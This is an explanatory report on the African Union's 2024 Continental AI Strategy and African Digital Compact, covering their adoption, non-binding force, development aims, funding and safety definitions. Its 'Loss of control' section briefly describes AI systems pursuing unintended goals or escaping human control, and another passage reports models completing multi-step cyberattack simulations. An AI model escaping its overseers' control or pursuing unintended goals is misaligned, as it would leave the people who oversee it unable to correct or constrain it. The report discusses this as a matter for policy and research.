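# The African Union's June 2024 ministerial session on ICT and the Continental AI Strategy

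## What the ministers decided in June 2024 and what force it has

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states. In June 2024, ministers responsible for communication and information technology in those states met online and endorsed two policy texts that the AU's secretariat had drafted. The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy) is a plan for how African countries should develop, use and govern AI. The African Digital Compact (the Compact) is a common African position on digital policy, with one chapter on AI, for African diplomats to take into United Nations negotiations that summer. The AU's Executive Council approved both texts in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July.

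Neither text is a treaty, and a government that ignores both almost certainly breaks no rule. The evidence is partly how the AU makes decisions and partly the Executive Council's wording.

### How a text becomes AU policy

The AU Commission, the permanent secretariat, does the drafting. It may make proposals to other AU bodies, and it drafts common positions for international negotiations. Member states make the substantive decisions. According to Amani Africa's *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023), they do so through the Assembly of heads of state, the Executive Council and technical committees.

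A draft on digital policy goes first to a Specialized Technical Committee, a committee of ministers for one policy field. The committee for communication and ICT (information and communication technologies) is one of fourteen that give the Executive Council specialist advice, according to a media advisory the Commission issued before the June meeting, *Second Extra-ordinary Session of the Specialized Technical Committee* (African Union, 2024). Experts review the text for a day or two, and then the ministers approve it and issue a declaration.

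The text then goes to the Executive Council, which is made up of foreign ministers or other ministers whom governments send. Under the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Before it votes, the committee of member states' permanent representatives has to recommend the wording, and the Commission has to state what the decision would cost. Once the Council adopts the text, it is official AU policy. Each government then decides whether to turn it into a strategy, a law or an institution of its own, which AU documents call domestication.

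In the *Decision on Streamlining of the AU Summits and the Working Methods*, the African Union's heads of state empowered the technical committees to decide matters in their own field, unless the decision has financial or structural implications. The Council may still take up such a decision if any member state asks. The ICT ministers could therefore perhaps have decided on the Strategy themselves in June, but they had already asked for both texts to go to the Council for adoption. The Commission announced the same plan before and after their meeting.

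### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The request for a common AI policy goes back at least to October 2019, when the ICT ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. According to the African Union report of that meeting, Egypt's minister Amr Talaat called for a group of African experts to develop a common approach to AI. The ministers took this up in the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration*, asking member states to establish a working group to study a common African stance, a continental framework for training and capacity building, and a think tank to recommend joint projects. The group first met in Cairo on 3–4 December 2019. Its members discussed an African strategy and compared what Algeria, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Uganda were doing, according to DataGuidance's *African Bodies*.

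The request that produced the two texts came four years later, when the ministers met in Addis Ababa on 23 November 2023. They approved a conceptual framework for the Strategy and asked the Commission to speed up work on the Strategy itself. They also asked it to write a digital compact as Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members were negotiating for their Summit of the Future in September 2024. To fit the UN's schedule, they wanted an extraordinary session in the first half of 2024 to consider both texts.

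The Executive Council adopted the conceptual framework at its session in February 2024. The Commission held online consultations in April and had the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) ready for validation in May. The AI working group, UN agencies and the regional economic communities (subregional blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa) had contributed to the draft, and UNESCO had given technical and financial support. Experts examined the drafts on 11–12 June, and the ministers met on 13 June.

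The Council probably approved the texts on 18 July, the first day of its two-day session in Accra. Amani Abou-Zeid, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said in an interview on Friday 19 July that the Council had approved them "yesterday", according to CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024). The process took less than eight months from the ministers' request to the Council's approval. That is fast for an organisation of this size, and it left governments only about a month between the validation draft and the June vote.

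### The session of 11–13 June

More than 130 ministers and experts took part online, according to the African Union Commission's press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Because that figure combines ministers and experts, it doesn't show how many governments sent a minister. Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for information, communications, science, technology and innovation, chaired the session. The ministers unanimously endorsed the AI strategy and the digital compact, and mandated the AU to organise a continental AI summit.

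Abou-Zeid told the meeting that AI systems should reflect Africa's languages, cultures and history. Moorosi went further, asking that Africa's needs and circumstances be taken into account when the world addresses "the artificial intelligence alignment problem". Researchers use that term for the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and to respect values that people would accept on reflection. The term does not specify which people, and her point seems to apply here, because a system could be aligned with its developer's intentions and still serve most African users poorly.

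Moorosi's remark gives little basis for a technical reading. She made it while arguing for Africa's place in global discussions about digital technology and demanding that Africans be able to develop their own technologies and have equitable access to resources. She most likely wanted Africa included in those discussions and had no particular research programme in mind. Neither the Executive Council's July decision nor the Commission's chapter on AI in the Compact mentions alignment.

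### Endorsed, adopted, domesticated

The ministers *endorsed* the Strategy in June, and the Executive Council *adopted* it in July. A member state *domesticates* it if it writes the content into its own policy or law.

AU writers do not keep to this usage, so readers cannot tell from the verb alone which body acted or how much weight its approval carries. The June press release uses "Adopt" in its title and "endorsed" in its first sentence, and further down the Commission explained that the texts would go to the Council in July for "consideration and adoption". The Council wrote that it "endorses" the two texts, then referred to them as "adopted" two paragraphs later. In a later notice, the African Union again wrote that the Council had endorsed the Strategy in Accra.

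Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), an entry in a database of digital regulation, wrongly dates adoption to 17 June 2024. The ministers had finished four days earlier, and the Council did not meet for another month. The date may be when the AU posted its press release online. The entry's classification is a bigger problem. It lists the Strategy as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement" that imposes a "design requirement" on AI development, with all 55 member states as implementers. A company that relied on the entry might conclude that 55 countries had agreed on binding rules for building AI systems, when none of them had signed anything.

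### What the Council's decision obliges states to do

The Council gave its approval in decision EX.CL/Dec.1268(XLV), at its forty-fifth session. The decision, which appears in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), covers the reports of several technical committees. Six of its 77 paragraphs deal with the ICT ministers' session, and the key one, paragraph 28, covers both the Compact and the Strategy.

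The Council then made requests. It asked member states to:

- support the implementation of both texts;
- have their diplomats at the UN argue for the Compact's main recommendations;
- take part in global negotiations on AI governance and promote the Strategy there;
- ensure access to energy, so that digital change reaches everyone.

The ministers asked the Commission to hold an African conference on AI in 2025, to develop AI strategies for sectors such as health and agriculture, and to send both texts to the UN Secretary-General. They also asked development banks, donors and companies for funding, naming the African Development Bank, the World Bank and Afreximbank.

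The form of the decision determines whether any of this binds a government. An older edition of the AU's rules of procedure provides for three forms, which the table compares with a treaty.

| Form | Effect on a member state |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Binds every state, which must align its national law where appropriate |
| Directive | Binds the states it addresses to an objective and leaves the means to them |
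| Recommendation, declaration, resolution or opinion | Does not bind; guides states and harmonises their views |
| Treaty | Binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force |

The Council's text "requests" action from member states and sets no measurable objective or date. The Council did not call it a regulation or a directive, nor did it label it non-binding. Judging by the wording, the approval of the Strategy is non-binding, unless later amendments to the rules changed these categories. This is an inference, but the opposite conclusion would be hard to defend legally.

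In paragraph 3, the Council stressed that the decision should have no financial, legal or structural implications "to the Union". This is weaker evidence about member states' duties than it appears, because the phrase concerns the AU's own budget and structure. It is also boilerplate. The Council used nearly the same words in February 2022, in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees*, so the phrase doesn't show how the Council regarded AI in particular.

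The best argument that the Strategy has some binding force comes from the rules on sanctions. The Assembly may punish a state that fails, without good cause, to comply with the "decisions and policies of the Union", for example by cutting its transport and communication links with other members. The Strategy is surely a policy of the Union. But the same rules require the Assembly to set a deadline for compliance and specify when failure will trigger sanctions. The Council set no deadline when it adopted the Strategy, and it is hard to see how a state could fail to comply with a request to "support" something.

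The Accra session, which closed on 19 July 2024, did not change the legal duties of a state that had no AI policy. Such a state did not have to write a national strategy, set up a regulator, report to the Commission or spend anything. None of the four requests was explicitly for a national AI strategy; that expectation comes from the texts that the Council approved. The most concrete step the state's government could take at once was to instruct its mission in New York, because the UN negotiations were still open. If the Council had issued a directive to adopt a national AI strategy by, say, the end of 2026, the state would have had to produce one but could have chosen its form. A regulation would have gone further, because its rules would have applied in every member state and the government would have had to bring national law into line with them where appropriate.

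The AU's earlier experience with a treaty in this field helps to explain why it chose a non-binding strategy this time. Heads of state adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. Five years later, ICT ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh were still urging governments to speed up ratification, and the convention entered into force only on 8 June 2023. It binds only the states that have ratified it, but later governments in those states cannot drop its obligations as easily as they could abandon a strategy.

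If the AU had chosen in November 2023 to negotiate a treaty on AI, it could not have finished before the Summit of the Future. A non-binding text gave all 55 states a common position in time for the negotiations, and its lack of legal force hardly mattered for that purpose. The lack matters much more for the parts of the Strategy that depend on governments restraining companies or themselves, because every state remains free to do nothing.

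### The African Digital Compact

The African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024) is the text written most directly for the UN. In its preface, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the Commission, urged African countries to coordinate their positions on digital policy and AI governance and to negotiate with one voice. The Commission's staff wrote the Compact with contributions from the AU's group of cybersecurity experts and technical support from GIZ, the German development agency. They clearly worked in a hurry, because the July version still refers in places to the "proposed" Compact, and the chapter on affordable access includes a paragraph copied almost word for word from the executive summary.

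Its substance is in ten "pillars". The first two cover affordable access and infrastructure. The next three cover uses of the technology: green and inclusive development, a digital economy with room for start-ups, and open-source tools for public services. The sixth covers cybersecurity and data protection, the seventh digital skills, the eighth AI, the ninth digital rights and privacy, and the tenth Africa's part in global digital governance.

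The AI pillar starts from the view that AI has great potential for growth and that states must deal with its social, security, ethical and legal problems to use it. The Commission then lists six groups of measures. On governance, it wants national AI strategies, risk-based regulation that promotes accountability and transparency, and national and regional bodies to monitor AI and check compliance with ethical standards. On benefits, it wants AI in public services, education, health and agriculture, and more awareness of its uses against climate risks. On capabilities, it proposes African datasets, shared national and regional data pools, research on ethical AI, and skills policies that take account of gender.

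The fourth group, on risks, includes reducing bias, narrowing gender and urban-rural gaps, and teaching people to recognise AI-generated disinformation and hate speech. The Commission also asks for stronger cybersecurity, so that AI systems meet the highest standards of safety and security throughout their life cycle, and for an assessment of AI's implications for peace and security in Africa. The remaining two groups cover investment, especially in small firms and start-ups, and cooperation, including a network of African centres of excellence and participation in global talks on AI governance.

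The oversight bodies are the most demanding item, and setting one up with real powers would be a substantive change for a state. But the Commission offered no deadline, budget or model statute for them, and it proposed "mechanisms" for monitoring progress without saying what they would measure.

The pillar is also an odd basis for a negotiating position, because nearly all of its measures are tasks for African governments. Only the last group concerns other countries, and it gives diplomats little to demand from them. It calls for Africa to take part in the discussions and bridge the technological gap with other regions. The tenth pillar is more useful because the Commission uses it to ask for fair representation of African states wherever governments negotiate digital rules, and for global solutions that take account of the needs of all regions.

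To carry out the Compact, the Commission proposes an African Digital Cooperation Forum, where governments, companies and civil society would share knowledge, bring investors to joint projects and harmonise digital initiatives across the continent. The Council's approval of the Compact did not create the forum, which would need a separate decision. In the opening paragraphs of the same decision, the Council recalled its moratorium on new bodies and offices and told the technical committees not to adopt structures or budgets that had not gone through due process.

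UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future. Several of its commitments are similar to the African positions on AI. Governments agreed to help developing countries build AI capacity, including through representative datasets and affordable computing power, and to support local solutions that reflect linguistic and cultural diversity. They also agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI with balanced geographical representation and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel and the dialogue answer the African demand for a voice, although the Commission had proposed neither in the AI pillar.

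This overlap is poor evidence of African influence on the UN text. The Commission had the UN's draft when it wrote the Compact and says throughout that it aligned the pillars with that draft, so some of the shared language probably came from the UN. Many developing countries outside Africa also wanted help with capacity and a larger say. Showing that the Compact changed the UN text would require finding a passage that African negotiators proposed and that was missing from the earlier drafts.

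## What the Strategy means by AI for African development

The Council's decision binds no government, so the Strategy can work only if governments find its argument convincing, and that argument is mainly about development. In the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission envisions a prosperous and integrated Africa in which responsible, ethical and "African-centric" AI drives inclusive growth and makes the continent a key player in the field.

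The executive summary lists five focus areas: benefits, risks, capabilities, cooperation and investment. In the body, the Commission adds a sixth, governance, and covers it first. The difference is mostly in layout, since governance is already the first of the summary's fifteen action areas. The chapters group those fifteen areas roughly as follows.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions and regulation |
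| Benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors; AI in private firms; start-ups |
| Capabilities | Data and computing power; skills; research; information integrity and media literacy |
| Risks | Ethical principles and inclusion; safety and security standards |
| Investment | Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; a voice in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |

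Eight of the fifteen are about using AI or building the means to use it, and two are about risk.

### Africa-centric, local first, people-centred

The Commission calls the whole approach "Africa-centric" but never defines the term. Abou-Zeid comes closest to defining it in the foreword, where she writes that the Strategy gives priority to developing AI systems and adapting them to Africa's context. A language model built in California would therefore qualify if it were retrained on Hausa, but not if it were sold unchanged in Kano. The African Union's June press release called the approach "Africa-owned", which is stricter because the retrained model would still belong to a Californian company.

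"Local first", one of the Strategy's guiding principles, means that AI in Africa should above all address African problems, such as healthcare, food security and water, with African solutions, and should develop local talent in the process. A Kenyan team's tool for diagnosing cassava disease clearly fits this principle. An imported tool that does the same job better and more cheaply is a harder case, because it addresses an African problem without being an African solution. The principle sets a priority without banning anything, so a government could probably buy the import while helping a local team to catch up. A data centre that served only foreign customers and trained no local staff would have little claim to support.

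Under "people-centred", the Commission repeats the sentence about African challenges and African solutions almost word for word, but adds a concern for well-being, inclusive growth and the needs of rural and remote areas. This amounts to a separate test of who benefits. A credit-scoring system built by a Nigerian company that works only for city dwellers with smartphones would be local but do poorly on this test. Spoken farming advice in a local language, available on a basic phone and running on a foreign model, would do well on it but only half satisfy "local first". The Commission doesn't rank the two principles, so governments will have to choose between them when they conflict.

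### From electricity to control

The Strategy's case for development is that African teams can build AI systems for African problems if several conditions are met. AI needs data centres and computers with powerful processors, which need steady electricity, and power cuts are common in most African countries. People need internet access to use AI and to generate the data that developers train it on. By the Commission's figures, internet use in Africa rose from 20% in 2015 to 40% in 2023. Developers also need data about African conditions and languages, as well as skills.

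Some countries still lack the basic electricity and internet access that AI depends on. The Central African Republic signed a continental declaration on AI in April 2025, when 7.1% of its people were online and 14.3% had electricity, according to Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025). An AI curriculum would change little there until the grid improves. The ICT ministers who endorsed the Strategy may not be able to do much about the grid, because another ministry is usually responsible for power supply. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center also points to a difference in political weight, since most African governments leave AI to their ICT ministries, whereas the United Arab Emirates put its AI strategy inside the prime minister's office.

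The Commission cites a 2023 count of 5,364 large data centres in 127 countries, of which Africa had 1.8%, or about 97. It adds, without a source, that data centres served only about 10% of the continent's demand. That figure is hard to reconcile with a later industry report, covered by Tech Economy, which found that customers outside South Africa fully used only about a third of the capacity built. If a shortage of data centres had left 90% of demand unmet, operators should not have had so much unused capacity.

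Part of the explanation is that operators build ahead of demand, planning 10 to 20 years out. In the Commission's 10% figure, "demand" may also include all the African data that foreign sites now handle. A government that assumed this demand came from customers ready to switch could end up financing a half-empty building. It would do better to find out first why organisations host their data abroad.

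The Strategy's priority sectors are agriculture, health and education, followed by climate adaptation. The Commission's examples include tools that identify crop diseases and predict farm prices, software that helps doctors read medical images, tutoring systems, and early warnings of floods and droughts. Its proposals are less detailed than its examples. It proposes centres of excellence to collect and share cases in all four sectors, but sets no targets for harvests, diagnoses or pupils.

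Building AI locally doesn't ensure that it reaches farms and clinics. Investors often favour financial technology and logistics over education, agriculture and governance, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*. The Commission's partial answer is to have governments buy AI for public services and to fund start-ups that work on development problems.

Finally, on ownership, the Commission writes that AI development in Africa should rely primarily on African governments and companies for investment "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". This is plausible up to a point. An African-owned data centre is harder for a foreign investor to close, but it still depends on imported processors and often on models that a foreign company can change or withdraw.

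### The economic estimates

The Commission bases its estimate for generative AI, which produces text and images, on a McKinsey study. It quotes a worldwide gain of $2.2–4.4 trillion a year, assumes that Africa captures 5% of it, and arrives at $110–220 billion a year. The 5% assumption has no evidence behind it. McKinsey's range began at $2.6 trillion, which would raise the lower figure to $130 billion.

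The other headline figure can't be right as stated. The Commission says Africa could gain as much as $1.5 trillion from AI, which it equates with 6% of African GDP. But in the same text it puts the combined GDP of the African free-trade area, which includes all AU member states, at about $3.4 trillion. Six per cent of that is $204 billion, while $1.5 trillion would be 44%.

The Commission's footnote cites *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC. The study gives no separate figure for Africa, but groups it with Oceania and "other Asian markets" and estimates the group's gain at $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, by 2030. The Commission's 6% is probably that percentage, rounded. Its $1.5 trillion looks like a tenth of PwC's worldwide total of $15.7 trillion, because the Commission also refers to estimates of what Africa would gain by "capturing just 10% of the global AI market".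 Cape Argus (2026) quotes figures from the mobile operators' association GSMA that put Africa's actual share at 2.5%, so reaching 10% would require a fourfold increase.

The organisers of a 2025 summit in Kigali promised a larger figure, $2.9 trillion for Africa's economy by 2030. This is about 85% of the GDP figure in the Strategy, and they did not explain whether it was one year's gain or the sum of several. The Commission acknowledges that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking", and that the effects on employment are not well understood. That gap in the evidence deserves more weight than any of the totals, so a finance minister could cite $110–220 billion to illustrate what might be at stake but could not base a budget on it.

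### What Kigali committed

The largest funding promise came from that Kigali meeting, the first Global AI Summit on Africa, held on 3–4 April 2025. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) and the country's ICT ministry hosted it in collaboration with the World Economic Forum, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025) lists the same three organisations. The programme listed a keynote by Lerato Mataboge, who succeeded Abou-Zeid as AU commissioner, and a panel with Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the new chairperson of the AU Commission, and the presidents of Rwanda and Togo.

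The full text of the resulting declaration appears in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The signatories are the AU, 52 African states and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital policy whose board includes 42 heads of state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are the AU members missing from the list. Among other things, the signatories undertook to:

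- create a framework for African open datasets and open AI models;
- deploy "sovereign" computing infrastructure in every region of the continent, and give universities and start-ups affordable access to powerful computers;
- follow an "Africa-first" approach when buying AI;
- expand AI teaching at all levels and strengthen PhD programmes.

The signatories wrote "we shall" in their commitments on data, computing and talent, but switched to the passive for money, writing that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. They did not list contributors, name a manager or set a date.

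In June 2024, the ICT ministers mandated the AU itself to organise a continental summit. The Kigali meeting did not formally meet that request because others convened it, although the AU spoke there and signed the declaration. The dialogue that the AU Commission held in Addis Ababa in May 2025 with Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, fits the request better. According to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), participants came from more than 40 African countries and included heads of state. The AU called it a "High-Level Policy Dialogue", did not present it as the summit the ministers had asked for, and planned another for February 2026. The dialogue arguably fulfilled the mandate under a different name, although the Kigali meeting produced more ambitious commitments.

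### Money promised and money spent

The $60 billion fund remained "largely on paper" nine months after Kigali, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality*. Further promises have followed, but they are not evidence that any money has been paid out. The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme launched a $10 billion initiative that they hope will create up to 40 million jobs by 2035, and East African ministers have proposed a regional AI fund, iAfrica reports.

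In November 2025, ministers from West and Central Africa made promises that outsiders can check. Under allAfrica's *Cotonou Declaration*, regional data centres should host at least 40% of critical government data by 2028, three regional AI centres of excellence should be fully operational, and 20 million people should have received digital skills training. The ministers promised only to "work to establish" the financing facility.

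Investors have put in far less. By Qubit Hub's count, 159 African AI start-ups had raised a total of $803.2 million by June 2025. The Kigali fund would be about 75 times as large. The money is also concentrated in a few countries. Mataboge told the Addis Ababa dialogue that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025.

Funding then weakened. Launch Base Africa (2026) reported in June that European development finance institutions, which had backed AI start-ups in 2025, had sharply cut their exposure and moved towards infrastructure debt and climate projects. African investors also pulled back, and five fund managers that had invested in AI in 2025, including LoftyInc Capital and P1 Ventures, had disclosed no new AI investments in 2026.

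Progress on computing power is hard to measure because the Kigali signatories set no baseline, quantity or deadline for the infrastructure they promised. Later, at the Addis Ababa dialogue, the Commission's deputy chairperson, Selma Malika Haddadi, put Africa's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 1%.

African-language data has the same problem. The Commission wants investment in language technology and in digitising languages for which little text or speech is available, but it does not say how many languages or at what cost. In November 2025, Smart Africa's board set up an Africa AI Council, as allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) records. Its members include the director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which gives researchers in the field a formal voice, but someone still has to pay for collecting the open data promised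 in Kigali.

### Who pays and who decides

The Commission calls for mainly African investment, but it also asks foreign governments and companies for financial and technical assistance. It wants a regional fund that would combine development, private and philanthropic money. In its call for action, it asks development partners to help states build datasets, computing power and skills, which, by its own argument, African control depends on.

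Critics of dependence start with data. The Commission writes that a handful of companies already hold most of the data on Africa's population. At a workshop recorded in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), a speaker warned that if outsiders train AI in Africa's more than 2,000 languages, indigenous people will bear the cultural bias. IPS's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) reports that policymakers meeting in Tangier, Morocco, in April 2026 argued for "sovereign data", which Africans would store, process and govern on the continent.

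Even the projects meant to secure sovereignty have foreign sponsors. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Kigali declaration. The Herald's *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council* lists eight independent members of the Africa AI Council, four of whom work for Google, Microsoft, the French telecoms group Orange and the Gates Foundation. Companies that sell AI in Africa are therefore advising on how Africa should reduce its reliance on them. This doesn't show that the four members steer the council's decisions, and seven ICT ministers also sit on it.

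The retreat of European lenders is more telling, because it shows what happens to start-ups when a funder's priorities change. But it only partly supports the case for African funding, since the African funds pulled back at the same time.

Defenders of foreign funding can point to the skills and laboratories it leaves in Africa. IDRC, a Canadian public funder, supports AI laboratories in public universities across sub-Saharan Africa, and three of their lead researchers joined the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026. This is IDRC's account of its own programme, so it is hardly neutral. Little is available to replace such funding at present, and the Commission calls private African financing for AI "insignificant".

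The terms of the funding probably matter more than its origin. Suppose a foreign cloud company offers a health ministry free computing power to train a diagnostic model on hospital scans. If the ministry keeps the scans, owns the model and can move it to another supplier, it has gained a capability. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the ministry must pay whatever the company charges after the free period or lose access to the model. The Commission asks governments for rules on where data may be stored and sent, but it sets no conditions on ownership or switching suppliers for the foreign help it requests.

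By April 2026 the AU's leadership was putting more emphasis on African money. Youssouf told finance ministers in Tangier that self-reliance was "no longer optional" as external financing shrank (African Union, 2026). He wanted Africa to draw on its own resources, including pension funds, and to fix the bottlenecks in energy, transport infrastructure and financing. Pension funds have to pay pensioners, so a power plant or a data centre with long-term tenants would suit them better than a start-up building speech recognition for Wolof. Their money might relieve the shortages at the start of the Commission's chain, but language data and tools for small farmers would still depend on public budgets or grants.

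## What the Strategy means by AI safety

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy discusses harm from AI in two places. Early on, it sorts risks into four classes. Much later, in section 2.4.4.2, it defines safe and secure AI and lists a different set of threats.

### Four classes of risk

The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Class | What the Commission lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
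| Environmental | Energy use, cooling water, electronic waste | A data centre draws on the same scarce water as the town beside it |
| System-level | Bias and discrimination, loss of privacy | A diagnostic tool trained mostly on European patients misses disease in African ones |
| Structural | Gender gaps, job losses, the AI divide, intellectual property | A chatbot replaces the staff of a call centre in Nairobi |
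| Risks to African values | Disinformation and hate speech, foreign influence, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, misuse of indigenous knowledge | A chatbot misrepresents a community's healing practices to its own young people |

The Commission doesn't define the classes. Roughly, a system-level harm comes from a fault in a particular system, whereas a structural harm can occur even if every system works as intended, such as when a chatbot puts people out of work.

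The boundaries between the classes are loose enough that even sympathetic readers draw them differently. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African think tank, adopts the four classes in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, but counts bias and data privacy as structural risks and damage to democratic processes as a system-level risk. Two governments using these headings could easily file the same AI incident in different places.

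A more serious gap is that weapons and attacks on infrastructure appear in none of the four. The Commission leaves them to section 2.4.4.2.

### Safety as computer security

In the Continental AI Strategy, the Commission writes that AI systems in Africa must be safe and secure. By this it means that unauthorised and malicious people must not get access to the systems, and that no data breaches may occur. If a security breach does happen, it must be promptly noticed, resolved and isolated.

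These are the ordinary aims of computer security. A hospital's AI triage tool could meet all of them, with no break-ins or data leaks, and still send home a patient with meningitis.

The definition is also narrower than the threats that the Commission goes on to list, which fall into three groups:

- **digital:** cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images, gender-based violence through technology, and illegal surveillance;
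- **political:** synthetic media that weaken democratic engagement and trust in government;
- **physical:** dangers that arise as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

Many of these threats don't require breaking into a system. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice to ask her son for money may be a paying customer of the voice-cloning service. The Commission obviously cares about such cases, so the definition is probably badly drafted. The wording could still matter, because the Strategy's eleventh action area calls for technical standards on safety and security, and a standards body that worked from the definition alone would write a cybersecurity standard.

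The three groups come from a British government paper on the safety and security risks of generative AI to 2025, which the Commission cites in a footnote. The paper's forecast ends at about the start of the Strategy's period, which runs from 2025 to 2030.

The entry on cyberattacks is probably the most out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone in its tests has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

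### How a wrong prediction could escalate a conflict

The Commission treats military AI separately from the three groups. It mentions autonomous weapons and the wider weaponisation of AI, but its most specific concern is software that predicts conflict. It warns that a wrong prediction could lead each side to keep raising its threat posture in response to the other.

Suppose two neighbouring states use AI to watch for signs of attack. The first state's system mistakes a seasonal movement of herders and trucks near the border for troops, and the army sends reinforcements. The second state's system correctly detects the reinforcements and predicts an attack, so that state's army mobilises too. This mobilisation is real evidence for the first system's prediction, which began as an error. Only the first step required a malfunction and none required an intruder, so the definition of safety that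 opens this section doesn't cover this case.

The AU itself wants to use AI to predict conflict. In April 2026, its Peace and Security Council (PSC), which is responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, requested AI tools for the Continental Early Warning System, including tools for "predictive analytics", in its *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026). The AU and the regional blocs had already adopted a roadmap for this at a workshop in Kigali in November 2025, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

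A false alarm in that system should be less dangerous than one inside an army, because it would go first to officials who can send a mediator. Governments might still act on it themselves. The PSC asked the Commission to consider ethics and limits on capacity, but not how often the predictions are wrong. That error rate should be measured first, because the Commission itself has warned about escalation.

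In the same communiqué, the PSC called for rules on weapons in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcome the more sober tone but want closer attention to autonomous weapons, drone warfare and algorithmic targeting. Armed groups on the continent already use drones. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) mentions that the Islamic State's West African branch has deployed armed drones.

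### Loss of control

Researchers who study frontier AI, the most capable current models, also use "safety" for a different problem. Even without an outside attack, a system may pursue goals its developers did not intend or escape the control of the people running it.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias. The paper describes safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, and uses "security" for protecting systems from misuse and attack. The Commission's definition mostly covers security in this sense.

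The Strategy does not discuss AI systems pursuing unintended goals or escaping control. The Commission's definition of AI almost excludes the problem, because it describes systems that work towards "objectives identified by humans". Moorosi raised alignment at the June session, but in the Strategy the word means agreement with other plans. For example, the "Artificial Intelligence Alignment" column in one table lists ways that AI could serve Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan.

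Three passages come closer. The most relevant concerns resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021. The rights commission called on states to keep AI under human control and wanted that requirement codified as a human rights principle. It also committed to studying what standards the new technologies would need. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, lists the resolution among the frameworks the Strategy builds on.

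But the AU Commission only describes resolution 473 in its survey of earlier initiatives, and none of the Strategy's recommendations or actions repeats the demand for human control. The resolution also addresses states, which can accept a duty to keep control without knowing how to check that they have done so. For example, a civil servant who approves every payment an AI agent proposes is formally in control, but has little control in practice if the agent proposes 4,000 payments a day.

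The second passage recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. The passage does not specify what position the Commission should take.

The third is a request that member states develop rules for the safety and security problems of "advanced and complex AI Systems". A government could use this to regulate loss of control. But the Commission doesn't say what makes a system advanced, and its only definition of safety would lead drafters back to breaches and unauthorised access.

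### Three test cases

**An election deepfake.** On the night before a presidential vote, a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race spreads through messaging apps. The Strategy covers this case best. The Commission lists election manipulation among the risks to African values and synthetic media among the political threats. It also recommends laws on digital platforms, strategies against disinformation and media literacy teaching.

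All of that takes months or years, but the electoral authority has only a few hours. It needs someone at the platform who will answer the phone, and a trusted way to tell voters that the recording is fake. APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security* reports that Morocco's foreign minister asked the African Union Peace and Security Council (PSC) for something closer to this, calling for monitoring, early warning and rapid response to information manipulation. In its April 2026 communiqué, the PSC expressed concern about disinformation but set up no such mechanism.

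If attackers used an AI model to find a way into a national utility's control network and cut power to the capital, the entry on cyberattacks in the digital group would apply. So would the call to upgrade national cybersecurity in line with the risks posed by AI. The physical group might not apply, because the Commission's wording there concerns AI that operators have built into infrastructure, and the grid may contain no AI. The Commission also wants a centre of excellence to analyse threats to critical infrastructure.

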